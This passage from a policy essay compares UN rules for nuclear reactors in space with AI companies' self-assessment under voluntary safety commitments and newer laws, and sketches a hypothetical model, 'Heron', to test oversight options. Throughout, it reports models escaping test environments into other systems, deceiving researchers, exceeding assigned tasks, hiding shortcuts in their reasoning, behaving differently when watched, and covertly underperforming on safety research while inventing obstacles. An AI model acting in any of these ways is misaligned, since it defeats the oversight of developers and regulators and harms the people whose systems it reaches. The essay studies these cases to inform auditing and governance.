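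The limited UN evidence points the same way. At the working group's session in February 2025, Canada, Germany, Britain, the United States, ESA and the IAEA provided information on nuclear power in space. Russia and China are not on that list. However, this was only one session, and Russia had presented its general practice in 2020.

Military projects are likely to be the least open in any country. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's JETSON project is studying reactors that would generate electricity on board spacecraft. If such a reactor powered a radar or a jammer, the Principles would cover it more clearly than they cover SR-1, because the electricity would not be for propulsion. It would also be the kind of mission that governments rarely report to the UN.

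The Principles also fit a lunar reactor badly, but for a different reason. A reactor that powers a base meets the condition that it not be used for propulsion. But Principle 3 lists interplanetary missions and Earth orbits as permitted uses for reactors, and does not mention the surface of the Moon. A government could call a Moon landing an interplanetary mission, though the negotiators probably did not mean the term that way.

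An accident on the Moon would be unlikely to hurt anyone on Earth, but it could harm people and research there. The temperature swings by 250 degrees or more between day and night, which makes the core hard to cool evenly, and a meteoroid could hit the plant. An explosion could throw radioactive particles a long way because there is no air to slow them. The Safety Framework focuses on the Earth's biosphere, so it is least useful for this kind of accident.

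### Proposals for more openness

The Outer Space Institute wants governments to reconsider inspections before launch, and looks for a legal basis in existing treaties. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before an activity that could cause "potentially harmful interference" with their activities in space. A state that expects such interference from another state's activities may also request consultations. The 1975 Registration Convention requires states to report what they launch, although many do this poorly, especially for military satellites.

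Neither treaty is a strong basis for a safety inspection. Article IX protects other countries' activities in space, but a failed launch would mainly harm people on the ground. The article also sets up no formal review. The United States has resisted inspections before launch in the past. During talks in 1963 it said it would accept them only as part of a specific disarmament agreement, and it rejected the Soviet offer of 1988, which was probably aimed at American missile defence.

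Inspectors with radiation detectors could still measure the enrichment of SR-1's fuel. They could also confirm that the reactor had not run at significant power, since a used core emits gamma rays from fission products such as caesium-137. They would learn much less about whether the reactor would stay off in a crash.

The Lunar Policy Platform, a non-governmental organisation, told the technical subcommittee in February 2026 that it was starting yearly consultations on lunar reactors to inform the working group, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026). It has also published a guide to sharing information about lunar missions. Consultations cannot compel disclosure, but they need no consensus among a hundred governments and could start before the reactors exist.

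Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty may be the most practical route for SR-1. The International Institute of Space Law reads it as a duty of transparency. The article applies to space activities in general, so a dispute about propulsion or enrichment would not matter. NASA could send the UN its assessment under Article XI while maintaining that the Principles do not cover the mission. The weakness is that NASA would decide how much to include.

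A reactor on the Moon would also come under Article XII, the treaty's rule on reciprocal visits. This would give other governments a treaty right to visit the reactor, though they have never had such a right at a launch site. They would have to get to the Moon to use it, and by then the reactor would probably be running and too radioactive to examine closely.

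## The Seoul commitments: AI developers assess their own models

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary rules that rely on self-assessment as heavily as the Principles do. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments at a summit in Seoul but gave nobody the job of checking whether the companies kept them. Laws have since made some publishing and reporting compulsory, but the companies still make nearly all the safety judgements themselves.

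### What the companies promised

The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. By February 2025, the British government had added more names, bringing the total to 20, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

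Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company sets thresholds for the risks it would find intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It tests its models against those thresholds before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model poses too much risk, the company adds safeguards, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better protection against theft. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is enough, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

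Under the Seoul commitments, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below a set threshold. The Principles contain no similar promise to cancel a launch when the safety assessment goes badly. But the company itself determines whether its promise applies, because it picks the threshold, runs the test and estimates the remaining risk. Governments and independent testers contribute where appropriate, and in practice the company decides when that is. Each company must also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess its models and check its conduct, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

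Companies can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. They should still share more with their home governments. They can also change their approach, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

### One model from test to release

OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the company's own approach, including where it goes further than the law. A newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers what the law requires.

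In summer 2026 OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for hacking. Separately, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during an internal hacking test. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the AI model host it affected. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. It restricted its research systems' network access and postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It was also rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

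Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. The company released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

Reaching the threshold therefore did not prevent the release, but it required OpenAI to add safeguards and then judge whether they were good enough. OpenAI's judgement that the model reached the threshold is easier to check than its judgement of the safeguards, since anyone with access to the model can see whether it breaks into a test system. Judging the safeguards means forecasting whether they will hold against every future attacker, much as NASA estimated how often a plutonium capsule would break.

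OpenAI's leaders can also overrule the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such decisions. A panel convened for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended removing that power. It also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely "rather than after", which implies that some of these assessments had come late.

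OpenAI has since described checks that begin earlier. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers contain the model in a sealed environment, then test and monitor it while staff use it, and then protect against misuse once the public has it. OpenAI calls this defence in depth, the term Principle 3 uses for reactors.

In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that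 nobody predicted.

### The White House promises of 2023

The Seoul text repeats much of an earlier set of promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where the documents showed that the company had kept its promise. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

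The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent. Together the companies earned about 8 of 48 possible points (three indicators for each of 16 companies), and eleven scored nothing.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some signatories build few models of their own and may have had few weights to protect. The scores are therefore weak evidence of poor security, but they show how little the public could confirm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the White House designed the commitments, with no way to monitor them. It is also unclear how much the promises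 changed companies' behaviour, since a company could score well for things it would have done anyway.

### Missed deadlines and thin frameworks

The Seoul commitments had a clear deadline, which made one promise easy to check. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025 and mentions a public tracker that civil society groups released afterwards. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the tracker, found that companies had fallen short but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons.

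*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had not published a framework. By June 2026, Z.ai and Mistral still had none. Z.ai's position is to defer to government guidance, which a member of the index's panel called "complete passivity".

Twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

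The companies scored worst in areas that matter for self-assessment. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The American launch rules of 2019, by comparison, set a numerical limit on the probability of a large radiation dose. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, without making clear who would make the final decision.

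Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks promise, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. They concluded that the frameworks are more useful for developing a company's own methods than for holding it to account. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also criticizes many frameworks for not connecting a model's abilities to the real-world harm they could cause.

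The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades involve judgement and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but it publishes the evidence behind the grades.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework published | EU Code of Practice | Overall grade |
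|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | No public position | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | No public position | D- |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | No public position | F |
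| Mistral | Signed | No | Signed | F |

xAI had a framework, but the panel found no procedure at the company that linked crossing a threshold to the decision to release a model, and gave it a failing grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, which covers a company's tests and what it reports about them.

### Weaker promises, often unannounced

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

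Anthropic's change is the best documented. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy turned some binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, such as considering a pause in development, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral promises. Some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies in different countries stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

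The Seoul text commits a company not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, and it makes no exception for competition. There is a serious argument for stopping only when rivals stop. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But a company that adopts this condition has replaced its Seoul commitment with one that depends on what its rivals do.

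In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often companies tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected every available public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the company published some account of what it had changed. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn of each material change, meaning one that altered what the commitment required.

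Of 392 material changes, the accounts missed 118 entirely. For another 134 they gave only a general indication, such as that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. This gives two rates of undisclosed change:

strict: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64 per cent

lenient: 118 ÷ 392 = 30 per cent

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, had concerned AI that sped up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate of progress in 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as sharper. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. It had met the February 2025 deadline with a draft, made a minor revision that month, and released its next version in August.

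Zhu also found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakening accounts for about 48 per cent of all material changes. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, and Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. But a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one, and companies were less open about weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict measure, their accounts failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

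Language models did much of the coding for the study, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The models' labels often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a summary may describe only the parts they worked on.

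A simple remedy is to publish a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

### What self-assessment caught and missed in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters reported that month that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, added that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

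This is the strongest recent case for self-assessment. OpenAI gave up a product that it expected to be a major improvement, and no regulator is known to have asked it to. By contrast, the White House never refused any of the nuclear launches that American panels reviewed. However, a model that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to withhold it. The decision not to release the model also did not by itself rule out using it internally. Outsiders cannot tell whether other models passed that should have failed, because OpenAI chose what to publish about the tests.

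The following month, Google disclosed a mistake that nobody outside the company could have found. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch it taking shortcuts, such as cheating on a task instead of solving it. Penalising the model for what it writes there may teach it to take the shortcut without mentioning it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied such a penalty. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

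Google published this to explain why it does not normally penalise written reasoning, and other developers can learn from it. The incident also shows that a training error can damage the evidence a company uses to judge its own model. Anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

OpenAI reported a more worrying failure in November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. Researchers gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16 per cent otherwise. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

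The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model had. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. The company's monitors mostly failed to detect the problem. The problem grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on its monitoring, but it did so about two months after releasing the model. The failure directly affects self-assessment because developers increasingly use AI to do safety research and monitor other AI. If a model does this work badly and the monitors don't notice, the company may rely on poor evidence and sincerely report that a system is safe.

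Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that these models were far ahead of the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

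OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous and may not represent their colleagues, and Mills gives no test results. Still, in the replies she quotes, the two companies do not dispute the main account. That account suggests that internal assessment can find danger that management then has to weigh against other interests, and that the public may hear of the disagreement only if employees talk to a journalist. If the companies respond by keeping their strongest models for internal use, the release decision will matter less, although developers usually publish their safety results at release.

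### What is no longer voluntary

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

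Both laws also require developers to send the state confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from internal deployment, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). These reports cover some of the risks that would otherwise go unreported when a developer decides not to release a model.

In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that decline to sign it, as Meta did, still have to meet the duties in some other way. Signatories give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, review them at least once a year, and send any update within five business days with a list of changes.

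The index summarises the deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
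| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Included in the 2 to 15 days |

Under the Code, a company also sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These deadlines are much more precise than the duty to warn in Principle 5. But California and New York define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model or its weights, and harm caused by a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

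The Hugging Face incident apparently fell outside that definition, probably because nobody is known to have been hurt and the breach happened during a test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Mission Local article by Brandon Pho headlined "California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks". If the law didn't cover the incident, Californian officials had no right to a report about an AI system that had got out of its developer's control, and the public account depended on OpenAI's willingness to give one.

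Voluntary reporting is patchy. According to the index, OpenAI said in a survey that it had no written policy requiring it to report incidents to any outside body, although California's law now requires such reports in serious cases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also agreed to share information about threats with one another through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the group announced that its members had done so, but did not say which members had shared information or what kind.

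The laws have not yet been shown to make changes to the frameworks easier to track. By Zhu's strict measure, the rate of undisclosed change was 60 per cent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference. Companies are expected to explain revisions under both the Californian law and the Code, but neither clearly requires them to list every commitment they weakened.

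Fining a company for breaking its own framework could encourage it to promise less. Zhu's figures do not show this so far, as the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78 per cent before the law took effect to 72 per cent afterwards.

### Who else may test a model

Outside testing still depends mostly on the developer's consent. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. When the magazine asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government described the Seoul commitments as a historic first.

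Access has improved since then. OpenAI leads the index on risk assessment partly because it works with a range of external testers, and Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. But companies can withdraw such promises. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found that the next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion and that its list of twelve changes omitted this one.

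Testers' conclusions are limited by the access a developer gives them. Someone who can only send requests to a model can prove that it has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. A failed attempt proves much less, because a more skilled tester might succeed or the model might be deliberately underperforming. To judge an explanation like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work, an outsider would also need training records and earlier versions of the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) is one proposal for closer access, but such access remains an exception that companies negotiate.

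SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that a developer could therefore understate the risks of its internal models, but considers the incentive to mislead weak because regulators can later use the developer's written reports against it. That argument is strongest when false claims are eventually discovered. A false claim about a model that never leaves the company might never be tested, and a company that believes its own mistaken assessment has no reason to correct it.

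European law goes further. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Principles do not give anyone a legal power to inspect. However, the Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, and it is less certain whether it applies to a model that an American company uses only internally.

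The US government has intervened without a dedicated inspection law. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded version of a model that had proved exceptionally good at hacking. Within days, according to the index, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Export controls let officials stop a release that the developer has judged safe, but do not require the officials to publish their own safety assessment.

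## What an AI version of the Principles could and could not check

No known work applies the Principles to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. They cover the atomic bomb, arms control, the IAEA and the regulation of power stations, but the review never mentions the Principles. The AI version below is therefore an illustration rather than an existing proposal.

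A fictional model called Heron makes it easier to test. Heron's developer trains it for four months. Staff then use it inside the company for three months, mostly to write code and run experiments, before customers get it. In the second month of internal use, Heron gets out of a test environment and into another company's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported similar cases, in which agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

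### Principles 3 to 7 rewritten for AI

| Principle | Duty of a launching state | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Use nuclear power only where other sources would not work "in a reasonable way"; keep hazards below set levels; keep a reactor off until it reaches its operating orbit | Build a model with dangerous abilities only if a safer one could not do the job in a reasonable way; keep the risk below a published level; isolate the model until its safeguards work |
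| 4 | Assess the whole mission and publish the results before launch | Assess the model and publish the results before staff start using it, and again before release |
| 5 | Warn the states concerned as soon as a malfunction could bring radioactive material back | Warn the organisations and governments concerned as soon as a model escapes its developer's control or someone steals it |
| 6 | Answer their questions promptly | Answer their questions promptly |
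| 7 | Share tracking data; help to find and clean up debris | Share evidence of what the model did; help to repair the damage |

Deciding what counts as a launch is awkward. If it meant release to customers, Heron would break into another company before its developer had to assess anything. If it meant the start of training, the developer would have to assess abilities that Heron did not yet have. First use by staff is a compromise, similar to the rule for reactors, which become dangerous when they start running. But it does not cover accidents during training. Developers would have to cover those separately, as OpenAI hopes to do with safety documentation for its largest training runs.

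The UN General Assembly wanted assessments to cover every system in a mission. For Heron, an assessment would cover its software tools, internet access, the programs that monitor it and the staff who can shut it down. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give good reasons for this breadth in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once a developer connects it to other software. A company may also let outsiders test its best-behaved model while its own staff use a riskier one.

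### Heron from training to clean-up

Outsiders can argue usefully about whether a spacecraft needs a reactor, because they can calculate how much sunlight it will get. They could not do a similar calculation for Heron, which has no single mission. Its developer would probably justify it by citing research, customers and perhaps a rival about to release a similar model. After the release, anyone could test an older, safer model on the tasks Heron was used for. If the older model did nearly as well, that would be evidence that nobody needed Heron for those tasks, but the developer could name other tasks. During the internal phase, outsiders would have only the company's stated reasons, if it gave any.

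The isolation rule is clear, but the evidence of compliance is in the company's own network logs. An outsider would probably learn of a breach only when Heron was found elsewhere.

Whether the developer assessed Heron at all is easy to establish once it publishes a report. Whether the assessment was sound is much harder. Suppose the company reports that Heron went through 300 tests without once trying to leave its environment. If the tests are independent and typical of Heron's work, a failure rate p would produce such a clean result only one time in twenty when

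(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent.

The tests therefore give reasonable confidence that Heron fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If staff run it 100,000 times a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

This calculation assumes that Heron behaves the same way in tests as at work. Unlike a plutonium capsule, a model might behave differently when it is watched. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer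 and more critical. Employees of AI companies are the kind of people who test models, but the effects were small on average and do not make testing worthless. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer ones.

Publication would help outsiders more than it did with Cassini in one respect. Anyone with an account could repeat some of Heron's tests after its release, while readers of NASA's risk estimates had no way to crash-test a generator. But they would be testing Heron with its safeguards on. To find out how dangerous it would be if those safeguards failed, they would need a version without them, which only the developer has.

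The break-in triggers the duty to warn. Instead of the orbit and fuel details in Principle 5, Heron's developer could report which model was involved, what tools and access it had, which systems it reached, whether copies were still running and whom to call. A satellite's orbit limits which countries might need a warning, but the developer may not know whom Heron has affected until it has read its own logs. The other company might notice an intruder without knowing that it was Heron, much as American sensors recorded Mars 96's re-entry without identifying the spacecraft. If the developer stays silent, nobody may ever connect the break-in to Heron.

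The US government has begun to ask for such warnings. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, and that this incident prompted the task force's first action.

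The duties to answer questions and help with repairs are the easiest to check, because the victim knows whether the developer has done them. Canada and Chile could both document what Moscow told them and when. But victims may not trust the developer enough to accept its help. Canada never took up the Soviet offer of specialists, and a company that Heron has just broken into may not want Heron's engineers in its network and would probably prefer copies of the logs. Under Principle 7, helpers should also take account of the special needs of developing countries, and a small government or hospital without security experts would need help more than a large technology company would.

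An AI version should leave out Principle 7's condition that others share their data only after official notice. A cloud provider or rival developer that detected Heron's activity should share the evidence even if Heron's developer had not given notice.

### How AI differs from a reactor in orbit

A rocket launch happens once, in public view, but Heron does most of its work in ordinary-looking data centres, and its developer may run dozens of versions of it. A report on the released version could be accurate and still contain little information about the version that broke into another company. Brundage and colleagues add that a small change, such as a new software tool or a looser filter, can make an audit out of date within days.

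Harm from AI can also be harder to trace. Laboratories could identify the fuel of Cosmos 954 from a few recovered fragments, but a fraudulent email or attack code written with Heron's help may contain nothing that identifies Heron. A stolen model can also be copied indefinitely and, unlike fission products, which decay, works as well in ten years as it does today.

The difference in liability may matter even more. If Heron were a satellite, the states that launched it would owe compensation for damage on the ground even if they had done nothing wrong. No comparable treaty makes a government pay for harm that a company's AI model does abroad. The victim would have to sue the developer, perhaps in a foreign court, and prove what Heron had done. Trout (2024), one of the works Hatz reviews, uses the law on nuclear power stations as a precedent. That law often makes the operator liable, limits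 how much it owes and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A similar rule for AI would give insurers a reason to examine developers before an accident, though they would need access to do it well.

### What the two technologies have in common

Few organisations can build either technology. Two countries had long experience of nuclear power in space when the General Assembly adopted the Principles, and six companies signed the White House's AI accord of September 2026. A small group is easier to watch, and outsiders notice when a member doesn't take part. A small group also has more influence over the rules. The two nuclear users could each block a text in COPUOS, and governments that want to regulate AI depend heavily on developers for technical knowledge.

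The Soviet Union had good military reasons to keep foreigners away from its radar satellites, and AI developers also have real secrets to protect. A developer that accidentally lets someone copy its model cannot get it back, and Brundage and colleagues write that thieves have taken AI research from at least two leading companies. Secrecy can therefore be both a sincere and a convenient reason to refuse inspection. Companies in other industries let outsiders read sensitive files in secure rooms under strict contracts. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a technical version, in which evaluators test a model without seeing it and the company does not see the tests. So far they have tried it only on small systems that customers do not use.

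Rivalry makes the problem worse in both fields, because each side fears that the other will gain from its caution. Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that complex safety technology was harder to share because each side risked exposing sensitive information, so cooperation required a high degree of trust. The history of the Principles fits this finding, since delegations agreed on re-entry warnings, which reveal little about a reactor, four years before they agreed on safety rules. AI developers may likewise find it easier to promise warnings than to open their assessments.

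Nuclear power sources in space and AI can both harm people in countries that had no part in the decision to use them. Canada had no say over Cosmos 954, and most countries have no leading AI developer within their borders. Those countries can demand information but have little to offer in return.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Many scholars reject nuclear models for AI. According to Hatz, they object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, companies lead AI development, AI changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers. Several doubt that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA could work.

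Hatz answers that a comparison between very different things can still be useful. It can provide concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. It is also useful to know if a successful nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who argued in 2023 that the difficulties of verification might shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on AI chips and prepare the methods early.

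One of these objections does not apply to the Principles, because they deal with accidents in a useful technology and not with weapons, but the objections about software and companies apply in full. Hatz's defence is convincing as long as nobody treats a resemblance as proof that a rule will work. The resemblance justifies asking why self-assessment failed to reassure Canada, but it cannot show that inspectors would have reassured anyone about Heron.

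### Who could check, and what they would learn

A check on Heron could address whether an undisclosed model exists, whether the developer followed the rules, and whether its safety assessment is sound. The table compares the main proposals. Its entries on what each proposal could reveal are inferred from the published descriptions, and the audit costs are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

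| Check | Undisclosed model? | Rules followed? | Assessment sound? | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, limited assurance | No | Obvious breaches only | Partly, for one system | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
| Audit, moderate assurance | No | Yes, where auditors look | Mostly | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 with investment |
| Audit, high assurance | Yes, if large | Yes | Yes, barring sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
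| Audit, very high assurance | Yes, even if fairly small | Yes, even against deception | Yes, as far as current science allows | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |
| Government tests before release | No | Partly | Partly | No estimate; voluntary scheme since June 2026 |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | If insiders talk | If insiders talk | Only flaws that insiders have noticed | No estimate; possible now |
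| Monitoring chips and data centres | Yes, if large | Partly | Very little | No estimate; needs research and new devices |

For limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and otherwise mostly trust the company. They could discover that Heron writes working attack code, but not that its developer has a second model. For moderate assurance, auditors spend months repeating a sample of the company's tests, reading its records and interviewing staff. They could tell whether the company had published only Heron's best results, but they would still assume that nobody was deliberately deceiving them.

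High assurance means years of continuous access and the right to examine anything, including how the company uses its chips. The auditors would know about Heron while it was still in training. Very high assurance adds several audit teams and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China, but in January 2026 they considered it infeasible and high assurance very difficult. The dates in the table therefore depend on large investments.

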